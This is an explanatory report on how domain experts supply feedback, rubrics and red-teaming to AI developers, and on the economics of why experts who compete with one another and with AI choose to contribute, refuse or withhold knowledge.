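# Keeping domain experts contributing to AI feedback and oversight when they compete

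## What experts supply to AI developers and how they come to compete

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them on text and then refine them with feedback on their answers. Almost anyone can give feedback on a dinner recipe, but for a drug dose, a merger contract or a chemical synthesis the developer needs a domain expert, someone whose professional or research training in the field makes their judgement credible.

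Most of what domain experts supply is expert feedback, meaning the labels, rankings, model answers, grading criteria and corrections that developers use to train or test a system. Some of it is oversight work, which aims to find out whether a system is safe and correct rather than to make it more capable. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems and found that researchers often left expertise undefined and rarely looked beyond degrees and professional certificates. Anyone judging a programme therefore needs to know what its experts had to show before they joined.

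### One physician, five kinds of work

For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote five hard scenarios and put them to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. One scenario concerned a woman expecting twins who had both pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and severe asthma. Labetalol, a standard drug for the blood pressure, can tighten the airways of someone with asthma. To an obstetrician, a good answer weighs the drug's benefit against this risk and asks how well controlled the asthma is. All three models presented the drug as simply forbidden.

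At a minimum, the obstetrician can label whether an answer met the standard on a particular point. In testing, the developer adds up these labels. In training, the developer uses a collection of them as an answer key to tune an automated grader, which can then mark far more answers than the obstetrician could.

She could instead rank two answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), 149 US physicians made 1,156 such comparisons in their own specialties, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and typically spent about two minutes on each. A system's test score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons. For training, developers use rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer and is used to steer the model being trained. Rankings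 are quick to collect, but they reflect the raters' habits as well as their knowledge. In that study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data vendor Scale AI, that reward models tend to pick up such surface features.

A model answer, or "golden output", is the reply the obstetrician herself would have given. The developer can train a model to imitate it or keep it as a reference for grading. Imitation may be less effective. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model directly on expert answers, and it scored 20.4% on part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations built with 262 physicians. When they had an AI system turn reference answers into grading criteria and trained the model on those, it scored 35.9%.

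Those criteria make up a rubric, a written list by which a person or a machine grades an answer. The one for the obstetric case has 42 items, each with a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed it. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a short rubric has one item of weight 5, on balancing labetalol's benefit and risk, and three items of weight 1 on layout. A neat answer that misses the drug question earns 3/8, or about 0.38. Something like this happened across the five scenarios. The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria and only 32–42% of the critical ones. (Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 0.60, so these figures describe hard cases and not a typical consultation.)

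In training, the same score becomes a reward. A common method has the model write several answers to one question, then pushes it towards those that beat the group's average. If the grader can only pass or fail an answer and every answer gets the same mark, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that for a model that succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers, the chance of this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. When every answer fails, a graded rubric can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In their experiment, scores varied within 44% of groups under a reward that blended an expert rubric with automatic measures, compared with 6.5% under pass/fail.

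The obstetrician's last product is a report on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail so that the developer can find and repair the fault. She might mention the asthma only in passing, or say that a colleague has already approved the drug. If the reply is dangerous, she records it with the prompt and her clinical objection. The developer can then train against the fault and reuse the prompt to test whether the repair holds. Automated tools also generate attacks, but *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, reports that manual testing takes both knowledge of the field and a sense of how to probe a model. The study also points to a lack of clear reporting standards, so a good report does not guarantee a repair.

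Paid contractors do similar-looking work when they write "stumpers", requests that a model cannot yet handle. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on conversations with more than 30 workers, reports that a contractor who has stumped the model usually then writes the rubric and the golden output for the same task. This makes the model more capable, so it is expert feedback rather than oversight work, even though it starts with making the model fail. Contractors may be unable to tell which of the two they are doing, because managers often refer to the developer only as "the client" and don't explain the purpose of the work.

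### Why developers still buy expert judgement

Some tasks need no expert grader because a computer can compare a final number with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests, and developers can train a model on the result. Dzieza traces the boom in expert hiring to the limits of this method, which made models competent at software but depends on a clear signal that few other kinds of work give. Developers responded by paying professionals to write down what good work looks like.

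AI systems have since taken over much of the grading too, and by some measures they do it about as well as one more expert would. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 and with GPT-6 Astra's at 0.59. The model fell short of the experts' agreement with one another only on soundness. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing pairs of AI-written research reports matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. That comparison used only ten pairs, and the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. On the clinical rubrics, three AI graders matched the expert's label on 92.8–94.6% of 552 criteria, well above the roughly 62% a grader would have scored by marking everything "not met". However, the clinicians rechecked the criteria where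 two or more AI graders disagreed with them, which may have raised the figure.

But this kind of agreement can mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, the AI judge correlated better with human evaluators than they did with one another. This was partly because it scored the best models too high and the worst too low, and the wider spread strengthened the correlation. A developer can still use such scores to find out which model won, but not to decide whether an answer is safe enough.

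AI judges can agree with experts on the best system but rank the others differently. Feng and colleagues gave three AI models the same comparisons as their physicians, and the models generally picked the same best system. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the physicians' and −1 the reverse, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. Pooling several models as a jury gave −0.067. The measure is coarse because there were only four systems to rank. OpenEvidence, whose clinical tool came first, also ran the surveys, though the physicians judged blind. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a starker disagreement over literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, while an AI judge that experts had not calibrated gave those drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490.

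Adding more AI judges does not establish whether their judgements are correct, since they may share a mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compared candidate judges for a dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that the comparison could not show whether any of them was correct. Checking that takes an expert, who can also be wrong but whose judgement the developer is trying to reproduce.

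Each graded answer now clearly takes fewer expert hours. Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade roughly 100 examples and explain their reasons, distilled the reasons into a rubric, checked it against expert labels they had held back, and had an AI judge apply it to a training set of 79,000 examples. They work at the asset manager Vanguard and had financial services in mind, but they ran the experiment on general search questions with a small model. Experts may not need to write the rubric themselves. In the HealthBench comparison, training on AI-written rubrics produced a score of 35.9% and training on human-written ones produced 34.8%, a gap too small to show that either is better. When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%.

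*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describes a similar division of labour for judging AI answers about the news. Senior practitioners explain in interviews how they reason, other experts label a reference set, and an automated judge then evaluates answers on its own. Judges calibrated this way beat uncalibrated models on every measure of source quality. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds such judges and so has a stake in the result, but the direction fits the rest of the evidence. Developers need fewer experts to mark answers in bulk, but still need experts to set the standard, supply references, and check the automated judges.

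### How experts reach the work

A few experts are employees of the developer. Many more work through a data vendor, a company that recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, and Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in a year. Developers and researchers also invite outside testers, as OpenEvidence did when it emailed surveys to physicians from a national directory. Other experts enter prize competitions and earn money only if they win. There are also unpaid volunteers, some of whom never chose to help an AI company. They edited Wikipedia or answered questions on Reddit, and developers used the text for training.

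Domain experts can be scarce in AI testing. Ren and colleagues interviewed mostly in-house and outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and researchers, along with one domain expert, whose field was risk and crisis management.

### Three kinds of competition

Experts compete with one another for work, prizes and credit, and would do so even if the AI system never improved. One of Mercor's contractors told Dzieza that when a manager announced new tasks, her colleagues would "jump on them like piranhas" while a bar showing how many remained slid towards zero. Contractors who could not keep pace lost their places to new recruits. Prizes and first positions on author lists are also scarce.

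Experts also compete with the AI they train. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," one contractor said in a report that Fortune relays. Several of Dzieza's interviewees had already lost work to AI and took up training it because they had few other options. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to teach its models the entry-level work of Wall Street, and adds that many workers see training AI as their best chance of staying relevant. These testimonies do not measure how many jobs any contribution has eliminated, but the mechanism is fairly clear. An obstetrician whose rubric improves a medical model makes every obstetrician a little easier to replace, and the resulting loss to the others, including those who refused to take part, is a competition externality.

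An expert's employer or client may compete with the developer even where the expert feels no threat. A bank charges for analysis that its former staff can teach to a model, and a law firm charges for drafting. Vanguard's researchers built expert judgement into their own system, and an employer in that position has a reason to keep its specialists' knowledge in-house. OpenEvidence competes directly with the general-purpose models in the physicians' comparison, and it receives more than a million questions a day from doctors that a rival would want. An obstetrician may therefore want to contribute but find that her hospital objects.

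### Public goods and the comparison with volunteers

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it. If the obstetrician's red-teaming report leads to a repair, every patient who relies on the model benefits, and so do the colleagues who left the testing to her. Those colleagues are free-riding. She will do the work only if she expects to gain more by contributing than by declining, which is called the participation condition. She weighs pay, credit and her interest in the problem against the hours she spends and any later competition her contribution brings about. The model's added safety counts as a reason to contribute only to the extent that it would not have come about without her.

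Much of what developers buy is not a public good in this sense, because they keep the rubrics and golden outputs to themselves. Oversight work comes closer to being one. Feng and colleagues released their questions and ratings for anyone to use. Forum AI publishes its standards but withholds its test questions, because a developer could otherwise tune a model to them.

Much of the best evidence on why skilled people give their time to a shared product comes from Wikipedia, open-source software, and citizen science, in which volunteers collect or classify data for researchers. All three have free-riders and contributors who care about recognition. Their public records show who did what and when each person stopped, whereas confidentiality agreements cover vendor projects. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the highest-quality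 human contributions come from unpaid communities. They warn that relying on pay alone can cause crowding out, in which people become less willing to help for its own sake once they are paid or controlled. Their position paper draws on older psychology and does not test the claim on doctors or lawyers.

Two differences limit the comparison. First, anyone can use what these communities produce. A Wikipedia editor can read the finished article, reuse it and point to her part in it, while a contractor can't do the same with a rubric that goes into a client's model. Second, until recently the work did not threaten the contributor's living. An obstetrician who wrote an article on pre-eclampsia lost no patients to it. The older studies mostly observed people who gave up little beyond their time, so they probably overstate how freely experts will contribute when they fear for their income.

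## Estimating whether an expert will take part or hold back

To estimate whether an expert will contribute, a programme can put a dollar figure, however rough, on each thing she stands to gain or lose. For the obstetrician, the participation condition holds when

P + C + K + S + bB > T + aL

P is her pay, C is what credit for the work is worth to her, K is the value of what she learns, and S is the satisfaction of helping. B is what the project's whole public benefit is worth to her, for instance because the medical model she uses at work makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Only a fraction of that benefit, b, depends on her taking part. She weighs these gains against T, the value of her time, and L, the earnings she expects to lose later because of the project as a whole. The fraction of that loss she would avoid by staying out is a.

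Pay is the easiest term to estimate. It has to be weighed against what the expert would otherwise do with her time, including the hours spent on any unpaid tests she must pass before a vendor gives her work. Credit has some value to a physician named as an author on a published test, but almost none to a contractor whose confidentiality agreement bars her from naming the client. Learning counts if she can use it elsewhere, as workers who train AI to stay relevant evidently expect to. Satisfaction comes from the act of helping, so she may enjoy it even if a colleague would have written the same rubric.

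The expected loss, L, is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If she thinks there is an even chance that the project will cost her $120,000 over the rest of her career, L is $60,000. Neither she nor the developer can know this figure with any confidence. But the value of a often matters more, since it can range from practically zero to one, depending on what the developer would do if she said no. If an equally good obstetrician is waiting to take her place, the developer gets the same rubric anyway, and refusing saves her nothing.

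By the same reasoning b is zero too, and an appeal to safer medicine will move her only if she gets satisfaction from helping.

### Why 3,000 experts would each accept a bad deal

Suppose, using invented figures, that a data vendor offers 3,000 obstetricians 100 hours of work each at $150 an hour. Each values her time at $80 an hour, so she receives $15,000 for hours worth $8,000 to her and nets $7,000. Together, the 3,000 make a model good enough to cost each of them $60,000 in later earnings. This example leaves out credit, learning and the other terms, and assumes that every contribution matters equally. One obstetrician's own work then accounts for 1/3,000 of her loss, or $20, which is far less than the $7,000 she nets, so she accepts.

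The other 2,999 experts also accept, and each ends up $53,000 worse off than if the project had never happened. If she alone had refused, the others would still have cost her $59,980, and she would have gone without the $7,000. Accepting therefore leaves her $6,980 better off than refusing, but it costs her colleagues $20 each, or $59,980 in total. This loss to her colleagues is the competition externality, and nothing in the vendor's offer makes her take it into account.

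If the obstetricians decided together, they would turn down anything below $680 an hour, which is $80 for their time plus $600 for lost earnings. The vendor can hire them for $150 because each decides alone.

Vendors do recruit on this scale. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor's 30,000 contractors together earn more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each. Many of them may need the money, and the formula can account for that. An obstetrician whose hospital has cut her hours might value her time at $30 an hour instead of $80, so she would net $12,000 from the same offer. She also has less future income to lose. If AI puts experts out of work, developers may therefore find it easier to recruit them for further AI training.

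### Why someone with unique knowledge would refuse, or agree and hold back

Suppose one obstetrician has worked out a safer way to perform a rare operation on twins in the womb and never published it. The developer cannot learn it from anyone else, so her a is 1. She weighs $7,000 against the whole $60,000 and refuses. To change her mind, the vendor would have to pay more than $680 an hour, the same rate the 3,000 would have asked for as a group.

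With the same pay and the same total loss per expert, the decision changes between eight and nine people:

| Experts who share the knowledge equally | Loss to each from her own contribution | Her gain from accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | $20 | $6,980 |
| 100 | $600 | $6,400 |
| 9 | $6,667 | $333 |
| 8 | $7,500 | −$500 |
| 1 | $60,000 | −$53,000 |

No programme will be able to count its experts this precisely. Still, a pay rate that fills every place for general obstetricians may fail to attract the few people whose knowledge the developer can't get elsewhere, and a high overall acceptance rate would hide that failure.

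Instead of refusing, the obstetrician with the unpublished technique can accept the 100 hours, write good rubrics for ordinary cases and leave out the operation. She collects her $7,000 and gives up little of her advantage. This withholding may be more common than refusal, because the developer can't easily notice it.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) presents an economic model of when skilled workers hide what they know. An employer often doesn't know what a worker knows until she reveals it, so it cannot make her wage depend on revealing it, and she loses no immediate pay by keeping quiet. She only has the trouble of keeping the knowledge off the record, by documenting less or moving conversations to a private channel. She hides it if revealing it would weaken her later bargaining position enough to outweigh that trouble. The model also implies that she has less reason to hide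 something once her colleagues have revealed most of it. If so, the first experts to share a technique take the greatest risk, and later ones may need less persuading.

Some employees are hard to replace as teachers of AI. Sarah O'Connor's Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which wanted AI to pick out the news and financial documents relevant to its investment decisions. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help. A smaller model that Bridgewater trained with its own experts and data reached about 85%. O'Connor expects such experts to have more leverage than they realise, and she asks whether it would be safer for them to keep selling their knowledge by the hour. She weighs this against the chance to shape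 tools they will have to use, more interesting roles and perhaps higher pay.

### How much experts expect to lose

The calculation depends on the loss the expert expects, even if she is wrong. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues asked 1,039 full-time US workers what AI might do to their current job within five years. About 35% thought it could do most of the job, though most of these expected it to need oversight. Another 55% thought it would handle only routine parts, and 11% thought it could do none of it. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the same people would probably expect AI to do more of their job now.

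More recent evidence comes from mathematics, where AI has moved especially fast. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. The survey asked about "the probability of you continuing in academic math", as quoted in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), and about 70% of the 268 respondents said it had fallen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic post. The researchers had planned a small survey of their own department before it spread to other universities, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

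These mathematicians feel threatened, but the survey does not show that they are keeping their knowledge from AI developers. Their use of AI suggests that a threat can push people toward the technology instead. 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet over 60% were paying for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT. The report attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Buying an AI subscription is not the same as teaching an AI system, but the pressure resembles that on the 3,000 obstetricians, because a mathematician who stops using AI falls behind her competitors without slowing the technology.

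### The $10 bonus that 41% of informed workers refused

To find out whether people hold back, researchers have to ask them for something. Cullen, Li and Li asked in more than one way and got quite different results.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the 30 March 2026 version of a paper by Cullen and colleagues. They recruited 971 participants from Prolific, a website where people answer research surveys for pay. A randomly chosen half watched a video about how developers can train AI systems on records of workers' behaviour, including the viewers' own survey responses. The other half watched an equivalent video that left out AI training. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. In the group that had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% in the other group. The informed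 group was also significantly less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage. With roughly 485 people in each half, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points.

In the 2025 draft, the effect on a similar question was much smaller. Cullen and colleagues asked participants whether they were willing to let the researchers use their "responses and metadata from today's survey" to develop AI models. In the control group, 94.9% agreed. The video about AI training reduced this by 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

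The two experiments differ in several ways. In 2025 the researchers asked for permission without offering money for it. The 2025 video was about employers. It explained that AI models could study recordings of customer calls, mouse clicks and a consultant's slides, but it didn't mention survey answers. The 2026 video covered the work that participants were doing at the time. The 2025 question may also have reduced the difference between the groups, because it told both that the data would go into AI development, so the control group learned the main point just before answering.

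An extra $10 should make people more willing to share their data, yet refusals among the controls were about 5% in 2025 and 25% in 2026. Perhaps the offer to buy the data made participants see it as worth keeping, or another year of news about AI had made them warier. Relative to these baselines, the effects of the two videos look more alike, with refusals 57% higher in the informed group in 2025 and 64% higher in 2026. The 2025 figure is too uncertain to prove that the underlying effect is the same, but the increase in the gap between groups from 3 percentage points to 16 doesn't necessarily mean that workers had become five times as sensitive to AI training.

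The paper's emphasis also changed. The first finding reported in the 2025 abstract was that workers adjust what they contribute once they know about AI training. By 18 March 2026, an abstract for a University of Toronto seminar, CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), led instead with workers' beliefs that they had valuable undocumented knowledge and could choose how much to withhold.

In the 2025 data, more than 80% of participants already said they knew things about areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects that their employer's documents and training materials did not cover. The researchers then asked about five ways of sharing such knowledge. The video raised the average share of participants who were unwilling from 12.8% to 17.2%. The share unwilling to document their work in detail rose from 9.7% to 14.0%, and the share unwilling to accept more monitoring rose from 19.5% to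 24.2%. The video had no clear effect on whether people said they would work more slowly or less carefully under surveillance. All of these answers are people's predictions about themselves, and they may behave differently when a manager is standing at their desk.

Another question from 2025 is directly relevant to competition between experts. Participants named the payment they would want for a 100-minute survey meant to train an AI model to answer as they would. A random half also read a warning that the researchers might use other people's data instead if their price was too high.

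| | Average price without the warning | Average price with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | $49 | $37 |
| Told about AI training | $63 | $42 |

Knowing about AI training seemed to raise the price people asked, but not by enough in either column to rule out chance. The warning that someone else could supply the same answers lowered the price in both groups, by $12 among controls and by $21 among people who had just learned that their answers might help to replace them.

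Few of these participants were the domain experts that developers find hard to recruit. In the 2025 sample, about 7% were healthcare practitioners and 1% worked in law. In both years, the data at stake came from a side job, not the participant's profession.

### Sharing with colleagues or with an AI system

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to professional work in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing, all of whom had done similar tasks before. Each spent about an hour on a simulated problem from their own occupation. The human resources staff, for instance, had to respond to an employee who complained privately about a manager and asked them not to file the complaint. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why and discussed it with two simulated coworkers played by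 an AI model. The same model then turned the knowledge in what they had written into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, which participants could correct.

Song and colleagues then asked each participant whether their organisation could put this material in a shared repository. They told a random half that human professionals would reuse it and the others that AI systems would. In the human group, 30 of 31 people agreed (96.8%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 99%), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group (76.7%, 59% to 88%). If the recipient made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time.

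That result is fragile, because if one more person in the AI group had agreed, the figure would have been 5.3%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. However, participants gave broadly similar answers when the researchers offered to place the material in an actual repository, so the gap probably isn't explained by the organisation being hypothetical.

Song and colleagues found little sign that people who agreed to help an AI system then held back more than those who agreed to help a colleague. Among those who agreed, 87% in the AI group released their written reasoning, compared with 90% in the human group. Fewer released their conversations (65% and 63%), and participants worried that others might take private remarks out of context. However, participants could only tick whole categories of material they had already written, so the experiment would not have caught someone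 who left her best idea out of the task from the start.

People in the two groups gave different reasons. Helping others was mentioned by 16 of the 31 people in the human group and 8 of the 30 in the AI group. One participant liked giving advice to coworkers and trainees but was "hesitant to share with AI tools". In the formula, her S depends on who receives the help. Five people in the AI group and one in the human group worried about being replaced professionally.

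The AI group expected sharing to weaken their influence as experts more than the human group did (4.07 against 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also expected to have less control over how others interpreted their knowledge (4.70 against 3.94). But the two groups did not differ significantly on whether sharing would make their expertise less unique, which is the loss that matters most in the example of the obstetrician's operation.

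Participants also rated what would make them more willing to share. Credit for reuse scored 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the human group, and the ability to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution scored 6.03 and 5.26. The difference in the ratings for credit is the most reliable of these findings. Song and colleagues compared 13 such ratings without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance. Both groups welcomed protection against being replaced, with no significant difference between them.

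### Where the calculation falls short

The experiments support part of the calculation. People lowered their price when they remembered that others could replace them, and three-quarters of Song's AI group agreed to share even though some feared the consequences. The refused bonus is much harder to explain as a way of protecting future income.

Suppose that a developer trained an AI survey-taker only on the 971 participants' answers, and that everyone's answers mattered equally. To justify turning down $10, a participant would have to expect the system to cost her 971 times that, or $9,710, which is a lot to lose from a side job answering surveys. A real developer would also use many other people's answers, so hers would matter even less.

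Some participants may have overestimated their importance or thought their background was unusual. Others may have wanted privacy, which could explain why a quarter of the controls refused. But random assignment should have spread privacy-minded people evenly between the groups, and the informed group still refused more often. Fairness is one plausible motive, because $10 may seem insulting once you know a company could use your answers to replace you. Control is another, and it fits the ratings in Song's experiment. Some people may also have wondered what would happen if everybody sold. Neither experiment separates these motives.

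All of them can go into the formula through S, the satisfaction of helping, if S can be negative. For an expert who feels used, it is. Unlike the loss of earnings, this feeling does not shrink as more people join. One obstetrician among 3,000 has only $20 of her own earnings at stake, but she may dislike the project just as much as if she were its only contributor. A developer who considers only the money will therefore overestimate how many specialists in large fields will accept.

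Such feelings probably reduce participation less when the pay is higher. A mild objection can lead someone to turn down $10, but the obstetrician's objection would have to outweigh nearly $7,000 for her to turn down the vendor's offer. Neither experiment tested sums of that size, so assuming that 41% of doctors will refuse would be a mistake when planning a well-paid medical programme. The tested refusal rates also varied. Informed participants in 2025 refused to share their survey answers about 8% of the time, and Song's professionals refused the AI system 23% of the time, so the way researchers make the request clearly matters too.

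A programme can get a better estimate by making real offers to a small random sample of the experts it wants, at two or three rates of pay, and recording who accepts at each rate. It should look at the scarcest specialists separately, since a high overall acceptance rate can hide their refusals. Experts who accept may still hold back, so the programme also needs to test them on cases whose solution depends on the specialist knowledge it hopes to buy.

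The offer also has to explain what the work is for. Contractors often don't know, and an experiment that doesn't tell them will overstate how many will stay. In early 2025, fewer than one in ten of Cullen's participants correctly answered all three opening questions about the role of human work in training AI. A two-minute video improved their scores on a later set. An expert who signs up without understanding the purpose can learn it just as quickly from a colleague or a newspaper.

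## Deciding who owns the contribution and who bargains over it

The 3,000 obstetricians who each accepted $150 an hour would have held out for $680 if they had decided together. Their bargaining position depends partly on who owns what they produce. Cullen and colleagues explain that US copyright law gives employers ownership of the materials staff create on the job, and that employees generally have no explicit right to the data their work generates. Contractors' rights depend on the contracts they sign.

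One remedy is to let each expert own her data and sell it for AI training. When Cullen and colleagues described three policies to the participants who had learned about AI training, roughly two-thirds wanted individual ownership (70% in the draft's text, 64% in its chart). About 46% wanted to own the data jointly with colleagues, and the same share wanted a ban on using it for AI. But the economic model in the same paper suggests that individual ownership can leave workers worse off than a ban would.

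### Two experts and one buyer

Suppose, ignoring wages, that two obstetricians each own a set of data. A developer could earn 100 from both sets together but 80 from either one alone, because the obstetricians know many of the same things. Buyer and seller have equal bargaining power, so they evenly split whatever a deal adds.

If the obstetricians sell separately, the developer negotiates with each of them expecting to get the other's data anyway. Each obstetrician's data then adds only 20, so she gets 10. The developer pays 20 in total and keeps 80. If they sell together and the talks fail, the developer has nothing, so a deal adds the full 100. The pair gets 50, or 25 each.

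An obstetrician with no rival would have received 40, half of 80. Because the other is also willing to sell, her price falls to 10, and that loss of 30 is the competition externality. The loss grows as the two sets overlap more. If either set alone were worth the full 100, the second would add nothing, so the women would get nothing by selling separately but still 25 each by selling jointly. If the two sets had nothing in common and were worth 50 apiece, each woman would get 25 either way, and they would have no reason to organise.

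### What happens when the AI becomes the employer's fallback

Cullen and colleagues' model adds wages, time and the possibility of hiding knowledge. It has one firm and several workers, and runs over two periods. An example is a hospital with three equally skilled obstetricians. The figures below are invented, but the example follows the model's rules.

In each period, the hospital agrees on a wage with each doctor, who then decides how much of her knowledge to put into her work. Her contribution in the first period is her output, and the record of it also trains an AI system for the second period. The hospital can't tie her wage to knowledge it doesn't know she has, and the two sides can't fix the second period's wage during the first, so they bargain again once the AI exists.

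By then the hospital has a better fallback. Without AI, an empty post produces nothing. With AI it produces A, which depends on what all the doctors revealed earlier. Their contributions are substitutes, meaning that each one improves the AI less when the others have already contributed a lot. If a doctor's work is worth θ and she receives a share γ of whatever employing her adds, her second wage is

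w₂ = γ × max(θ − A, 0)

Let θ be 100 and γ one half, and suppose the AI can copy the best doctor on record at 60% of her output.

If the law bans surveillance, the hospital has no records and no AI. Each doctor earns 50 in both periods, and the hospital makes the same amount from her work.

A doctor who is unaware of the AI contributes everything and earns 50 in the first period. In the second, the AI could produce 60 without her, so she adds only 40 and earns 20. Output hasn't risen, because she still does the job better than the AI would, so the AI's only effect is to move 30 from her to the hospital.

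Doctors who are aware of it have a reason to hide what they know. In the extreme case, hiding costs nothing and everyone hides everything, so first-period output and wages are zero, the AI learns nothing, and the second-period wage is back at 50. Doctor and hospital each end up with half of what they would have had under a ban. Other outcomes are possible in the example, because once two doctors have shared everything, the third protects nothing by hiding. Cullen and colleagues prove that everyone hiding everything is the only outcome if workers can do so at no cost, every extra contribution improves the AI, and the AI never outperforms a worker.

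Under individual ownership, a doctor can take her data out of the AI if her second-period talks fail. She no longer has a reason to hide anything, since she can still sell whatever she reveals. However, the hospital still has an AI worth 60 from her two colleagues' records, so she earns 20, the same as when she was unaware. For three or more equally skilled workers whose data are perfect substitutes, Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership is always worse for the workers than a ban, even if each can claim all the value that employing her adds.

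Under collective ownership, the hospital has no doctors and no data if talks fail. The doctors' union therefore bargains over the full 100 per post and gets 50 for each member. Nobody gains by hiding, as long as a doctor's pay never falls when she contributes more.

| | Doctor, period 1 | Doctor, period 2 | Doctor, total | Hospital, total per doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on surveillance | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
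| Hospital owns the data, doctors unaware | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Hospital owns the data, doctors hide everything | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Individual ownership | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Collective ownership | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Collective ownership matches the ban here only because this AI is worse than the doctors. If the AI could produce 120 in each post, the union would get 60 per doctor in the second period, compared with 50 under a ban and nothing under individual ownership.

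A hospital that expects its doctors to share freely has no reason to accept collective ownership, since it makes 130 from each doctor without it. But with these figures, the hospital does better on average under collective ownership if the chance that every doctor hides everything exceeds 37.5%. Real doctors can't hide all of their skill, so a real employer would need a stronger reason to accept it.

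The model fits experts hired to write rubrics less well than it fits employees whose ordinary work leaves a record. It assumes that sharing takes no effort and hiding may take some. But rubric writers have to put effort into sharing, and if a group divides its income equally, each member has a reason to leave the writing to the others.

### When training an AI raises the expert's own pay

In this model a better AI can only weaken a worker who doesn't own her data. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, get a more mixed result by assuming that the manager can't see how hard the worker tries. The worker decides how much to train an "AI twin" that imitates her way of doing the job. The manager sees only whether the result is good, and so offers a bonus for good results that is just large enough to make the worker's effort worthwhile.

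Let p be the chance of a good result when she works with the AI, q the chance when the AI works alone, and c the cost of her effort. The bonus has to be c/(p − q), and what she gains after subtracting her effort is

U = qc / (p − q)

If the AI often succeeds alone, a good result is weak evidence that she did anything, and the manager has to offer a larger bonus to keep her working. She therefore gains from training that helps the AI on its own and can lose from training that mostly helps the two of them together. Some invented figures show how:

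| | Before training | Training mainly helps the AI alone | Training mainly helps the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success together (p) | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Success of the AI alone (q) | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Cost of her effort (c) | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Bonus for a good result | $25 | $32 | $16 |
| Her gain (U) | $10 | $19.20 | $7.20 |
| Lowest stakes at which the manager keeps her | $50 | $109 | $30 |

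The stakes are the difference in value to the manager between a good and a bad result. On a task with stakes of $1,000, a worker nearly doubles her gain by training the AI to work alone. With stakes of $100, the manager would drop her and use the AI by itself. A worker who foresees this stops training the AI just before that point. A worker who thinks only about the current period trains it as much as she can, because that makes her current work easier, and may lose her job in the next period.

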